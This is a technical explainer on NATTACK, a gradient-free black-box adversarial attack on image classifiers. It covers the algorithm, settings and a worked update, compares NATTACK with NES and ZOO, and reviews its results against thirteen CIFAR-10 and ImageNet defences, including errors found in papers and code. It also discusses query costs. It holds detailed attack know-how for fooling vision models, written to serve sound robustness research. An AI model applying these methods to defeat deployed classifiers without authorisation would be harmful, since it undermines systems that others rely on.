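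On CIFAR-10, $z$ has one coordinate for each of the image's 3,072 colour values. On ImageNet it also has 3,072 coordinates, arranged as a 32 × 32 picture with three channels. Before the tanh step, bilinear interpolation enlarges this picture to full size, filling in the new pixels with weighted averages of their neighbours. For a 299 × 299 image, the attack searches over 3,072 numbers instead of 268,203. As written, the formula produces blurred copies of the photograph, which clipping brings within $\varepsilon$ of the sharp original. An attacker can avoid the blur by enlarging only the change and adding it to the full-size image.

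*Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (2018) describes a version of the NES attack that, like NATTACK, searches over fewer dimensions. It draws only low-frequency noise, which varies smoothly across the image.

Other attacks use tanh to map the noise straight into the ball, with

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\tanh(\delta)$$

No colour value can then move by more than $\varepsilon$, so the attack needs no separate projection into the ball. *Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Transferable Model-based Embedding* (2019) uses this formula with a $\delta$ from a neural network. Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision*, draw $\delta$ directly from a Gaussian and clip only to keep the colour values between 0 and 1. They learn the Gaussian's width as well as its mean.

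### One round of the algorithm

Each round of NATTACK has five steps:

1. Draw $b$ vectors of standard normal noise, $\varepsilon_1, \dots, \varepsilon_b$.
2. Form $z_i = \mu + \sigma\varepsilon_i$ and convert each $z_i$ into an image in the ball.
3. Submit the $b$ images and compute the margin loss $f_i$ of each from the returned scores.
4. Standardise the losses by subtracting the batch's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Call the results $\hat f_i$.
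5. Move the mean:

$$\mu \leftarrow \mu - \frac{\eta}{b\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{b}\hat f_i\,\varepsilon_i$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. After the last round, the attacker draws images from the final distribution and submits them until the classifier mislabels one.

The published algorithm doesn't check for success while it runs. But every image it submits is already inside the ball, so an attacker can stop as soon as the classifier mislabels one. When Dolatabadi and colleagues ran NATTACK with 20 samples per round, they checked every 200 queries, or once every ten rounds.

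Li and colleagues used these settings:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Maximum number of rounds | 600 |
| Samples per round, $b$ | 300 |
| Variance, $\sigma^2$ | 0.01 (so $\sigma = 0.1$) |
| Learning rate, $\eta$ | 0.008 |

The NATTACK paper describes both the mean and the variance of the distribution as unknowns, but the algorithm learns only the mean. The researchers chose the standard deviation $\sigma$ by grid search, trying a set of values and keeping the best.

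These settings defeated most of the defences the researchers tested. Against the others, the attack worked on about 90% of images, and they then adjusted the learning rate and the number of samples for the remaining images. They used the same procedure against every defence, but their final success rates include images that received this extra tuning.

Standardising the losses provides a baseline and also removes their scale, so steps do not shrink when the losses do. With standardised losses, the attack converged at a constant learning rate. Li and colleagues say it would otherwise have needed a more elaborate schedule.

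The logarithms in the margin loss can also affect how many queries an attack needs. Suppose the correct class has a probability of 0.999 and its nearest rival rises from 0.0001 to 0.0002. The gap between the probabilities barely changes, but the gap between their logarithms falls by 0.69. In an experiment on 200 CIFAR-10 images, Krone and colleagues found that their own attack needed an average of 107 queries with the logarithms and 579 without them.

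### A worked update

For example, the input could be a single mid-grey colour value, $x = 0.5$, where the ball around it has radius 0.031. The starting mean is $\mathrm{artanh}(0) = 0$, and $\sigma = 0.1$. For noise values of 1, −1, 0.5 and −0.5, the classifier's scores give losses of 2.0, 3.0, 2.2 and 2.8, respectively.

| Noise | $z$ | Colour value submitted | Loss | Standardised loss | Standardised loss × noise |
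|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.531 | 2.0 | −1.213 | −1.213 |
| −1 | −0.10 | 0.469 | 3.0 | 1.213 | −1.213 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.525 | 2.2 | −0.728 | −0.364 |
| −0.5 | −0.05 | 0.475 | 2.8 | 0.728 | −0.364 |

The mean loss is 2.5 and the standard deviation is 0.412. Without clipping, the first two colour values would have been 0.550 and 0.450. The last column adds up to −3.153, so the new mean is

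$$\mu = 0 - \frac{0.008}{4 \times 0.1}\times(-3.153) \approx 0.063$$

Positive noise gave lower losses, so the mean moved in the positive direction. If all four losses had been ten times smaller, the standardised losses and the step would have been the same. The new mean corresponds to a colour value of 0.5315, which is slightly outside the ball. The algorithm leaves the mean there because it clips only the images it submits.

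The attack estimates which way to move each of a real image's thousands of coordinates from the same 300 losses. If the loss depended linearly and equally strongly on 3,072 coordinates, and there were no clipping, one round with the paper's settings would move each coordinate about 0.0014 in the right direction, plus a random error of about 0.0046. The error is about three times as large as the useful movement, but errors from different rounds partly cancel while the useful movements add up. After 43 rounds, the useful movement would total 0.062, enough to bring a mid-grey value to the edge of the ball, and the accumulated error would be about 0.030.

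### Choosing the starting mean

The simplest starting mean is the position of the original image, with or without a little random noise. Li and colleagues report that a better starting mean often leads to an adversarial example in fewer than 100 rounds. To find better starting means, they trained a regression network, which predicts numbers instead of a class. They adapted an existing network trained to label objects in photographs pixel by pixel, changing its last two layers so that it outputs a 32 × 32 picture with three channels.

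To train it, they first ran NATTACK on images from the training set and collected pairs of original and adversarial images. For each pair, the network learned to predict the offset between them before the tanh step:

$$\mathrm{artanh}(2x_{\mathrm{adv}} - 1) - \mathrm{artanh}(2x - 1)$$

For ImageNet, the offset must also be reduced to 32 × 32. The paper writes this as the inverse of the enlargement, although enlargement has no exact inverse for most images. To attack a new image, the attacker adds the predicted offset to the image's position and starts there.

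On ImageNet with 40 samples per round, the network raised the success rate from 82% to 91.9%. Against the defence that randomly resizes and pads images, it reduced the average time to find an adversarial example from 70.8 to 48.2 seconds. These times cover only successful attacks, so the two averages may come from different sets of images.

The times also exclude the collection of the training pairs, each of which requires a complete run of NATTACK. An outsider who pays for every query would have to attack many images before the network saved money. The extra queries matter less to a researcher testing a defence, who can query the model freely.

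### Comparison with the NES attack

The table compares NATTACK with the NES attack of Ilyas and colleagues, using the settings from the original papers.

| Step | NES attack | NATTACK |
|---|---|---|
| Kept from round to round | One image inside the ball | The mean of a Gaussian, which may lie outside |
| Noise | Added to the colour values, with $\sigma = 0.001$ | Added before the tanh step, with $\sigma = 0.1$ |
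| Samples per round | 50, in opposite pairs | 300, all independent |
| Images submitted | The current image plus noise, without clipping | Images clipped into the ball |
| Objective | Raise the target class's probability | Lower the standardised margin loss |
| Update | A step of 0.01 by the sign of the estimate | A step in proportion to the estimate |
| Projection into the ball | After the update | Before each query |
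| Result | One image | A distribution of images |

Li and colleagues see a deeper difference, which is that NATTACK does not depend on estimating the classifier's gradient. The NES attack, they write, needs a fairly accurate estimate, which is unreliable when the classifier is not smooth. They argue that a lack of smoothness therefore does not hinder NATTACK.

The formulas don't support such a sharp contrast. Let $h(z)$ be the loss after the tanh step and clipping. Without standardisation, the two attacks estimate

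$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{NES attack:}\quad & \nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}[f(x + \sigma\varepsilon)] \approx \frac{1}{b\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{b} f(x + \sigma\varepsilon_i)\,\varepsilon_i \\
\text{NATTACK:}\quad & \nabla_\mu\,\mathbb{E}[h(\mu + \sigma\varepsilon)] \approx \frac{1}{b\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{b} h(\mu + \sigma\varepsilon_i)\,\varepsilon_i
\end{aligned}
$$

Both attacks apply the same score-function estimator to different functions, so each estimates the gradient of an average loss, whether or not the classifier is smooth. NATTACK is gradient-free in that it never backpropagates through the model, but it does estimate a gradient.

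NATTACK differs from the NES attack mainly in what it smooths and where it projects. Its noise is also much wider, with a standard deviation at mid-grey of about 0.05, or 50 times that of the NES attack. Wide noise can reach across flat steps in a loss. But if the NES attack used $\sigma = 0.1$ on the colour values, a typical change would be about three times the usual bound, and the attack would learn mostly from images outside that bound. NATTACK clips images before each query, so it can sample widely and still learn only from permitted images.

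Clipping also partly offsets the drawback of a fixed $\sigma$. For a mid-grey value, the edge of the ball lies at $z = 0.062$. If the mean moves two standard deviations past this edge, to 0.262, about 98% of samples are clipped to the same colour value, so the submitted images hardly vary in that value even though the noise is as wide as before. This helps if the best value is at the edge, but it gives the attack little evidence of a better value further inside the ball, because only one sample in 44 falls there.

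### Which changes made the difference

Li and colleagues modified the NES attack one change at a time until it was close to NATTACK, and measured its success rate against two defences on CIFAR-10, THERM-ADV and stochastic activation pruning (SAP). THERM-ADV combines thermometer encoding with adversarial training, and SAP randomly removes neurons.

| Version of the attack | THERM-ADV | SAP |
|---|---|---|
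| NES attack | 42.3% | 96.2% |
| With clipping before each query | 54.7% | 97.7% |
| With the tanh step as well | 83.3% | 98.9% |
| With standardised losses as well | 90.9% | 100% |
| NATTACK | 91.2% | 100% |

With all three changes, the NES attack comes within 0.3 percentage points of NATTACK on THERM-ADV and matches it on SAP, as one would expect if both use the same estimator.

On THERM-ADV, clipping before each query added 12.4 points, the tanh step 28.6 and standardisation 7.6. The researchers credit the improvement to the smoothed objective and the change of variables. The test does not show why the change of variables helped so much. A search over fewer dimensions cannot be the reason, since on CIFAR-10 the vector $z$ is as large as the image. Tanh may reduce the noise on very dark and very bright values, or it may change the effective width of the samples. Testing a version with rescaled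 noise but no tanh step would help to separate these explanations.

The researchers also made the changes in only one order, and the effect of each change can depend on those already made. The SAP results add little evidence, because the unmodified NES attack already succeeded on 96.2% of images, leaving almost no room for improvement.

The ready-made implementation in advertorch, a library of attacks from the Royal Bank of Canada, clips before each query and standardises the losses, but it adds the noise directly to the colour values and has no tanh step. It therefore lacks the change that improved the attack most against THERM-ADV. By default, it also runs only 40 rounds of 100 samples, or 4,000 queries per image, compared with up to 180,000 under the paper's settings. A defence that withstands this version at its default settings has therefore passed a weaker test than the one in the paper.

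### Low average loss and the chance of success

Li and colleagues argue that if the average loss over the distribution is small, a sample from it is likely to be adversarial. For the margin loss this does not follow. Let $q$ be the share of samples that the classifier still labels correctly. Misclassified samples have a loss of zero, so, leaving exact ties aside,

$$J = q \times (\text{average loss of the correctly labelled samples})$$

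A small $J$ therefore does not require a small $q$. Three made-up distributions show how far the average and the success rate can come apart:

| Losses of the samples | Average loss | Share misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| All 0.01 | 0.01 | 0% |
| 99.5% are 0 and 0.5% are 2 | 0.01 | 99.5% |
| Half are 0 and half are 3 | 1.5 | 50% |

The last distribution has 150 times the average loss of the first, but an attacker who samples from it needs only two tries on average to find an adversarial example, while the first never produces one.

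The paper also argues that because the expected loss falls from round to round, the chance of drawing an adversarial example rises, but this can fail too. Suppose half the samples have a loss of 0, which marks a success, and half have a loss of 1, so the average is 0.5. If every sample in the next distribution has a loss of 0.3, the average is lower but no sample succeeds. In the paper's experiments, however, the success rate grew steadily over the rounds, so such reversals may be uncommon in practice.

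Standardisation may be part of the reason. If 299 of 300 samples fool the classifier, the remaining sample has a standardised loss of 17.3, whether its raw loss is 0.01 or 10. The update therefore moves the mean away from that sample's noise by the same amount in either case. But if several samples fail by very different margins, the largest losses dominate the update.

By Markov's inequality, if the average loss is $J$, the share of samples with a loss of $t$ or more is at most $J/t$ for any $t > 0$. For example, if the average is 0.01, at most 10% of samples have a loss of 0.1 or more. However, any number of samples could have a loss above 0 but below 0.1, and all of those are failures.

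Moving the cut-off below zero closes this gap. Carlini and Wagner's original loss has a parameter $\kappa$ for this purpose, which gives

$$f_\kappa(x') = \max\Bigl(0,\ \log F(x')_y - \max_{c\neq y}\log F(x')_c + \kappa\Bigr)$$

Every correctly labelled sample now has a loss of at least $\kappa$, so the share of such samples is at most $J_\kappa/\kappa$. With $\kappa = 1$, an average loss of 0.05 would mean that at least 95% of samples are adversarial. The drawback is that the search also works on images that already fool the classifier, pushing them further past the boundary.

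The bound is useful only if the samples can bring the shifted loss close to zero. In advertorch, $\kappa$ is 50, and the library adds 0.00001 to every probability before taking logarithms. The gap between the logarithms therefore cannot fall below about −11.5, and the shifted loss cannot fall below about 38.5. Even if every sample fooled the classifier with complete confidence, the upper bound on the share of samples that fail would still be 77%.

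The published advertorch code also appears to choose its final image incorrectly. It gives higher values to more adversarial samples and moves the mean toward them, but returns the sample with the lowest value in the last batch. If 99 of the 100 samples fooled the classifier, the code would return the one that did not.

Krone and colleagues remove the cut-off, which allows the loss to become negative. An average below zero does not prove a high success rate either. If 20% of samples had a loss of −10 and the other 80% failed with a loss of 1, the average would still be −1.2. This does not affect their attack, because it stops at the first misclassified sample rather than relying on the average to judge success.

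The gap between average loss and success rate matters little to an attacker who needs only one adversarial example. Even if only one sample in ten fools the classifier, 44 draws will include a success 99% of the time. NATTACK's published success rates count an image as a success once the attack finds a single adversarial example, so they are not evidence that a typical sample is adversarial.

The share of samples that are adversarial matters more when the distribution is used to generate many adversarial examples for adversarial training with little computation, as Li and colleagues also suggest. If most samples failed, much of that advantage would disappear. One can measure the share directly by drawing fresh samples from the final distribution and counting how many the model mislabels. Later attacks use such counts to guarantee a minimum success rate.

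## NATTACK tested on thirteen defences

Li and colleagues ran NATTACK against 13 defences from 2018 and 2019 and two undefended networks, and compared it with white-box attacks and three other black-box attacks. It matched or beat the white-box attacks on most of the defences. Masked gradients probably explain some of those wins, while a weak white-box attack seems more likely to explain others.

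### The defences and the competing attacks

Seven of the 13 defences come from the ICLR 2018 group that Athalye and colleagues had already attacked, and an eighth is THERM-ADV, the combination of thermometer encoding and adversarial training. The two ICLR defences with vanishing gradients, PixelDefend and Defense-GAN, are missing, so the experiment doesn't cover that kind of masking. The other five are:

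- ADV-BNN, which adds random weights to adversarial training. The network learns a Gaussian for each weight and draws new weights whenever it classifies an image. *Adv-BNN* (2018) describes earlier defences with random components as meant to "hide gradient information from attackers".
- ADV-GAN, which trains the classifier together with a second network that generates the perturbations.
- Random self-ensemble (RSE), which adds noise inside the network, classifies the image several times and combines the predictions.
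- Pixel deflection, which replaces some pixels with randomly chosen neighbours and then removes noise from the image.
- The guided denoiser, a neural network that tries to remove the perturbation before classification.

Li and colleagues tested nine defences on the whole CIFAR-10 test set and the other four on 1,000 random ImageNet images. They took the dataset and perturbation bound from each defence's original paper. They counted any wrong label as a success and left out images that the classifier already got wrong.

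The white-box column is labelled BPDA but covers whichever attack suits the defence, including EOT for randomised defences and plain PGD where the gradients need no correction. The black-box competitors were ZOO, the NES attack and a label-only attack by Brendel, Rauber and Bethge. The table gives attack success rates in per cent. The last five rows are for ImageNet and the rest for CIFAR-10.

| Defence | Accuracy without attack | Bound | White-box | ZOO | NES attack | NATTACK |
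|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 87.3 | 0.031 | 46.9 | 16.9 | 40.3 | 47.9 |
| ADV-BNN | 79.7 | 0.035 | 48.3 | – | – | 75.3 |
| THERM-ADV | 88.5 | 0.031 | 76.1 | 0.0 | 42.3 | 91.2 |
| Cascade adversarial training | 75.6 | 0.015 | 85.0 | 96.1 | 68.4 | 97.7 |
| ADV-GAN | 90.9 | 0.031 | 48.9 | 76.4 | 53.7 | 98.3 |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | 66.9 | 0.031 | 95.0 | 92.9 | 95.7 | 100 |
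| Thermometer encoding | 92.8 | 0.031 | 100 | 0.0 | 96.5 | 100 |
| Stochastic activation pruning | 93.3 | 0.031 | 100 | 5.9 | 96.2 | 100 |
| Random self-ensemble | 91.4 | 0.031 | – | – | – | 100 |
| None (Wide ResNet-32) | 95.0 | 0.031 | 100 | 99.3 | 96.8 | 100 |
| Guided denoiser | 79.1 | 0.031 | 100 | – | – | 95.5 |
| Random resizing and padding | 77.8 | 0.031 | 100 | 6.7 | 45.9 | 96.5 |
| Input transformations | 77.6 | 0.05 ($\ell_2$) | 100 | 38.3 | 66.5 | 100 |
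| Pixel deflection | 69.1 | 0.015 | 97.0 | – | 8.5 | 100 |
| None (Inception-v3) | 78.0 | 0.031 | 100 | 62.1 | 100 | 100 |

NATTACK succeeded on every image for six of the defences and on more than 90% for another five. Only adversarial training and ADV-BNN kept its success rate at 90% or below. Li and colleagues ran the label-only attack on only one defence, input transformations, where it succeeded on 66 of 100 images, about the same rate as the NES attack.

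The columns are not strictly comparable because Li and colleagues retuned NATTACK for the images that survived the attack at its standard settings. They also tuned the main settings of the competing attacks, such as the batch size and noise width of the NES attack, but they don't describe retuning them for the images those attacks missed.

The 85.0% white-box figure for cascade adversarial training uses a different measure. Li and colleagues took it from Athalye and colleagues, who had reported 15% accuracy under attack. It is 100 minus 15, so it includes images that the network got wrong before any attack. The attack made the network misclassify about 80% of the images it had originally got right.

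There is also some doubt about the bounds. The code page of Li and colleagues lists the same success rates but different bounds for four defences:

| Defence | Bound in the paper | Bound on the code page |
|---|---|---|
| Cascade adversarial training | 0.015 | 0.031 |
| ADV-GAN | 0.031 | 0.015 |
| Input transformations | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Pixel deflection | 0.015 | 0.031 |

The first two differences look like an accidental swap of neighbouring rows on the code page, because Athalye and colleagues also used 0.015 for cascade adversarial training. The tenfold difference for input transformations matters more. Athalye and colleagues give 0.005 in their summary table but describe a root-mean-square change of 0.05 in their text. If the bound was 0.05, 100% success is a less demanding result, because a root-mean-square change of 0.05 is larger than any single change the usual 0.031 bound allows.

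### Adversarial training held up best

Against adversarial training, NATTACK succeeded on 47.9% of images and the white-box attack on 46.9%. Li and colleagues used only 1,000 images in this test, which gives each figure a margin of error of about three percentage points, so the one-point difference is not evidence that the gradients were masked. Athalye and colleagues had found no sign of masking in this defence either.

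Robust accuracy is the accuracy without attack multiplied by the share of images that survived the attack. Under NATTACK, it is about 45% for adversarial training, 20% for ADV-BNN, 8% for THERM-ADV and below 4% for every other defence. Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on unaltered images, from 95.0% for the undefended network to 87.3%.

THERM-ADV does much worse than adversarial training alone, so adding the encoding appears to have removed most of the training's benefit. Athalye and colleagues had found a smaller loss.

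### Masked gradients or a weak baseline

Among the defences with a large gap between NATTACK and BPDA, THERM-ADV is the best candidate for gradient masking, because BPDA only approximates the gradient of the defence's encoding. NATTACK succeeded on 91.2% of images and BPDA on 76.1%. But the 30% accuracy that Athalye and colleagues measured corresponds to a success rate of about 66%, so the 15-point gap between the two attacks is not much larger than the difference of about ten points between two runs of nominally the same attack.

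The gap for ADV-GAN is far wider, at 98.3% against 48.9%, but here the white-box attack was probably just poor, perhaps because it used an unsuitable loss or too few steps. ZOO, which succeeded on 76.4% of images, estimates the slope of the loss from very small changes to the input, so it follows nearly the same local gradient that backpropagation would compute. If ADV-GAN's gradients had been useless, ZOO should have failed too. As Li and colleagues describe the defence, the classifier also contains nothing that would block backpropagation.

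ZOO minimises the $\ell_2$ distance, so this argument assumes that Li and colleagues counted only results inside the $\ell_\infty$ bound. Under the same assumption, cascade adversarial training shows a similar pattern, with ZOO at 96.1% and the white-box attack at about 80%.

For ADV-BNN, a later test points to a specific weakness in the white-box attack. The attack in the original ADV-BNN paper draws one set of random weights per step and follows the resulting gradient, which may be unrepresentative. Zimmermann (2019), in *Comment on Adv-BNN*, averaged the gradient over many draws, as in EOT. On STL-10, another set of photographs in ten classes, this gave the following accuracies under attack:

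| Network | Attack | Bound 0.035 | Bound 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | PGD | 30.6% | 10.8% |
| ADV-BNN | One draw per step | 37.6% | 21.1% |
| ADV-BNN | Averaged gradients | 30.3% | 8.6% |
| ADV-BNN trained on the averaged attack | Averaged gradients | 31.2% | 13.4% |

The apparent advantage of the random weights disappeared once the attack averaged over them. Retraining ADV-BNN against the stronger attack recovered a little of it, but Zimmermann acknowledges that this may only reflect the choice of training settings.

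NATTACK does this averaging automatically. Each of the 300 queries in a round uses new random weights, so the update reflects their average effect. If Li and colleagues' white-box attack used a single draw per step, that could explain part of the gap between 48.3% and 75.3%, but it may not explain all of it. Averaging raised the success rate on STL-10 by 12 points, from about 37% to 49%, whereas the gap on CIFAR-10 is 27 points. Zimmermann did not test CIFAR-10 because of problems in the published code.

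RSE has no white-box figure because Li and colleagues found it unclear how to apply BPDA to it. NATTACK's 100% success rate shows that the defence fails, but without a gradient attack for comparison, it cannot show whether gradient masking was the reason.

### Where white-box attacks stayed ahead

NATTACK was less successful than the white-box attacks against two ImageNet defences. It succeeded on 95.5% of images against the guided denoiser and 96.5% against random resizing and padding, while the white-box attacks reached 100% on both.

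These differences probably understate the white-box lead. Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked the guided denoiser with a bound of 4/255, about half of what NATTACK was allowed. The denoiser is an ordinary differentiable network with no randomness, so they ran PGD through the whole system. Accuracy fell to 0%, and the attack also made the model output a randomly chosen target label every time. Because the denoiser's gradients were not masked, they contain useful information that a gradient-free attack doesn't use.

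For random resizing, Athalye and colleagues also aimed at randomly chosen labels, which is harder than causing any error. They counted an attack as successful only if the classifier gave a wrong label ten times out of ten. Li and colleagues describe no such rule, and their algorithm draws samples until one is misclassified. Against a random defence, such an attack can succeed by chance. If a defence mislabels a certain image 1% of the time, 300 attempts have a 95% chance of producing at least one error. NATTACK's results against the random defences may include some of these chance successes.

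NATTACK's apparent three-point lead over the white-box attack on pixel deflection may not be real. Athalye and Carlini used BPDA to reduce that defence's accuracy to 0%. Their 97% success rate was for targeted attacks, which had to produce the chosen label in nine tries out of ten. Li and colleagues also give 97.0% as the white-box figure. If that is the targeted rate, their table compares BPDA's results on a harder task with NATTACK's on an easier one.

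### Why ZOO failed on thermometer encoding

ZOO is also gradient-free, yet it scored 0% against thermometer encoding, where NATTACK scored 100%, probably because the changes ZOO tries are too small. Chen and colleagues used a step of $h = 0.0001$ in all their experiments. According to *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), the original thermometer experiments used 16 levels, so each level was $1/16 = 0.0625$ wide, or 625 times ZOO's step.

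ZOO can learn something about a colour value only if raising or lowering it by $h$ crosses a threshold. Colour values in an image file are multiples of 1/255, and the thresholds are multiples of 1/16. The closest pair is

$$\left|\frac{16}{255} - \frac{1}{16}\right| \approx 0.000245$$

which is more than twice ZOO's step. On CIFAR-10 the real change is smaller still, because ZOO applies its step before a tanh function that at least halves it. Starting from the original image, then, both queries in every pair produce exactly the same code, and ZOO's estimate of the classification loss has no slope in any direction. The other part of its objective penalises distance from the original image, so it gives ZOO no reason to leave. This explanation is an inference. Li and colleagues do not discuss the zero, and they may have changed ZOO's step or used a different number of levels.

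The NES attack's 96.5% success rate on the same defence fits this account. At that attack's original noise width of 0.001, 16 of the 256 possible colour values lie within two standard deviations of a threshold, so about 190 of the 3,072 values in an image with evenly spread colours would give some signal. NATTACK's noise is much wider, and about a third of its samples would cross a threshold 0.02 away from a mid-grey value.

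ZOO also did badly against random defences, with 5.9% on stochastic activation pruning and 6.7% on random resizing. The small step may again be the cause, this time because it amplifies randomness. ZOO divides the difference between two losses by $2h$, which multiplies any randomness in that difference by 5,000. If the defence's randomness changes the difference by 0.1, the estimated slope is wrong by 500. On ImageNet, though, ZOO was already weak without a defence, at 62.1%.

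Before NATTACK, *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) had already cast doubt on thermometer encoding as a defence by itself. It treats the encoding as a form of rounding and argues that rounding is unlikely to protect CIFAR-10 classifiers. One reason is that the perturbation ball here lets each colour value move across a range of 0.062, almost exactly the width of a level, so nearly every value can cross a threshold.

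### The correction to stochastic activation pruning

NATTACK's 100% success rate against stochastic activation pruning (SAP) needs a larger correction. SAP randomly drops neurons from each layer but is more likely to keep the more active ones. Li and colleagues took their SAP model from Athalye and colleagues' code, which contained an error.

Dhillon and Carlini (2020) reported the error in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning*. Dhillon had led the original work on SAP, and Carlini had written the faulty code. SAP is supposed to average its output over many passes through the network, but the code used a single pass. To keep the accuracy on unaltered images at about 83%, Carlini had to double the number of neurons sampled in each layer, which weakened the defence.

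Dhillon and Carlini restored the original setting and averaged over 100 passes. The old attack's targeted success rate then stayed below 50%, even after 10,000 steps. Adversarial images made for the undefended network succeeded 70% of the time, which suggested that SAP was masking its gradients. Dhillon and Carlini therefore ran the defended network forwards but took gradients from the undefended one, a form of BPDA. This reduced SAP's accuracy to 0.1%.

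SAP still fails, but the evidence is now the 2020 attack, because NATTACK's 100% success rate applies to the weakened version. The corrected SAP might be easier for NATTACK in one respect, since averaging makes the returned scores less noisy, but Dhillon and Carlini did not test a gradient-free attack.

### Speed

Li and colleagues plotted NATTACK's success rate on CIFAR-10 round by round and found large differences in speed that the final rates don't show. The rate rose fastest against the undefended network and much more slowly against SAP, although it reached 100% against both. If queries had been limited, SAP would have offered more protection than thermometer encoding, RSE or local intrinsic dimensionality. The four defences that include adversarial training in the usual sense (ADV-TRAIN, ADV-BNN, THERM-ADV and the cascade version) were harder to attack than the rest.

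The coding error may partly explain SAP's slow curve. Without averaging, each returned score depends on which neurons were dropped, so the attack needs more rounds to overcome the noise. RSE is also random, but it combines several predictions into each output, and NATTACK defeated it sooner.

For run times, Li and colleagues attacked 100 images on a machine with four graphics cards and averaged over the successful attacks:

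| Defence | Dataset | White-box attack | NATTACK |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAP | CIFAR-10 | 33.3 s | 29.4 s |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 3.5 s | 70.8 s |

NATTACK was slightly faster than the white-box attack on the small CIFAR-10 images, but took about 20 times as long on ImageNet, where some hard images took about an hour. Li and colleagues were surprised that the white-box attack was so much faster on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, and suggested that higher resolution leaves the gradients less obfuscated. But the defences and networks also differed between the two datasets, so the effect of resolution can't be isolated. NATTACK could run faster, since the queries within a round can run in parallel and the researchers timed a version that did not do this.

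### Transfer between defended networks

An attacker who cannot query a defended network might attack another one and reuse the adversarial images. To test this, Li and colleagues chose 1,000 successfully attacked images for each CIFAR-10 network and submitted the adversarial versions to the other networks. They did this for NATTACK and for the white-box attacks, and included two undefended networks.

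Most images that fooled one defended network did not fool the others. Images transferred better from defended to undefended networks than the reverse, and a shared architecture also helped. Images made for an undefended Wide ResNet transferred better to SAP and thermometer encoding, which use the same architecture, than to most other defences. They rarely fooled THERM-ADV, which also uses that architecture but adds adversarial training. Images made to fool the networks defended by adversarial training and ADV-BNN transferred fairly well to other defences, but those two networks resisted images made for other networks.

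Li and colleagues conclude that white-box attacks are less useful in practice than people often assume, because attacking a substitute may not work against a defended target. The SAP correction is a counterexample, since adversarial images made on the undefended network worked better than a direct attack on the defended one. But that was a favourable case, because SAP adds random dropping to an already trained network without changing its weights.

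NATTACK's images transferred less well than those of the white-box attacks. Li and colleagues suggest that gradients let the white-box attacks exploit features that the networks share. The loss function may also contribute. NATTACK's margin loss is zero as soon as the label changes, so it does not reward pushing an image further past the boundary, and a slightly different network may still classify the image correctly. Carlini and Wagner recommended a large margin $\kappa$ for transfer attacks for this reason, and Chen and colleagues set it to 20 for theirs. NATTACK in effect sets $\kappa$ to zero. Repeating the transfer test with a larger $\kappa$ would show how much of the difference comes from the loss.

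## What gradient-free attacks cost in queries

In the test on 13 defences, NATTACK could submit 300 images in each of 600 rounds, or 180,000 queries per attacked image. In a later test on an undefended network, it needed an average of 238 queries. Ilyas and colleagues reported in 2018 that Clarifai charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 predictions after the first 2,500. At that price, 180,000 queries would cost at least $426, while 238 would use less than a tenth of the free predictions.

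### How researchers count queries

A query is one image submitted to the model. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) counts an attack as successful only if it finds an adversarial example within $n$ queries. Counting rounds is a poor substitute for counting queries because one round can use many queries. In *Power Homotopy for Zeroth-Order Non-Convex Optimizations* (2025), for example, one attack tests a single image per iteration and the others test ten. When NATTACK takes "fewer than 100 rounds" from a good starting point, it can still use almost 30,000 queries.

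Researchers also have to decide which images to include in the average. Many average over successful attacks only. Others include the failures and count each as the full budget. If an attack succeeds on a share $p$ of images with an average of $m$ queries, and the budget is $Q$, the average over all images is

$$pm + (1-p)\,Q$$

The choice can reverse a ranking. Roith and colleagues ran several attacks that may change only one pixel of an ImageNet photograph, with a budget of 10,000 queries. One was a simple random search that keeps a change if it improves the loss. Another was consensus-based optimization (CBO), which moves a group of trial changes toward their weighted average. Against Inception-v3 they found:

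| Attack | Success rate | Mean over successes | Mean over all images | Queries per adversarial example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 4.3% | 32 | 9,571 | about 223,000 |
| CBO | 7.5% | 1,131 | 9,325 | about 124,000 |
| NES attack | 2.5% | 1,543 | 9,835 | about 393,000 |

Random search looks 35 times as fast as CBO when only successful attacks are counted, because it succeeds almost at once on a few easy images and fails on the rest. The last column divides the mean query count over all images by the success rate, which gives the number of queries per success, including those used on failures. An attacker who wants to minimize that number and doesn't care which images succeed would choose CBO.

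A third method averages only over images that every attack in the comparison succeeded on. This compares query counts on the same images but leaves out the hard ones. Adding a weak attack can therefore lower the averages of all the others.

Mean and median query counts can also rank attacks differently. In a targeted test on ResNet-50, Roith and colleagues measured a mean of 5,931 queries and a median of 5,305 for the NES attack, compared with a mean of 6,321 and a median of 3,730 for CBO. CBO needed fewer queries on a typical image but many more on the hardest ones. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023), a comparison of 59 black-box attacks, reports the mean, the median and the success rate for each query attack. Its averages barely changed across five random sets of 1,000 ImageNet images, although individual images varied widely.

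Many published tables mix new measurements with numbers copied from other papers. *STROKE* (2026) puts literature figures in one table and reruns on the same images, hardware and query count in another. For SimBA-DCT, an attack that adds wave patterns to the image, the published ImageNet results were a 97.8% success rate and an average of 1,283 queries. When Roith and colleagues reran its code, they got 86.9% and 2,112 queries, possibly because they used different images.

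### Why large images need more queries

To see how cost depends on the size of the image, suppose that the loss is linear and that its gradient $g$ has length 1. The attacker draws $b$ random directions $u_1, \dots, u_b$ with standard normal entries, measures the slope $g \cdot u_i$ along each, and forms the estimate

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{b}(g\cdot u_i)\,u_i$$

Choose the coordinates so that the first axis points along $g$. The first entry of $\hat g$ is then an average of $b$ squared normal numbers, with mean 1 and variance $2/b$. Each of the other $d-1$ entries is an average of products of two independent normal numbers, with mean 0 and variance $1/b$. Adding up the expected squares gives

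$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat g\|^2 = 1 + \frac{2}{b} + \frac{d-1}{b} = \frac{b+d+1}{b}$$

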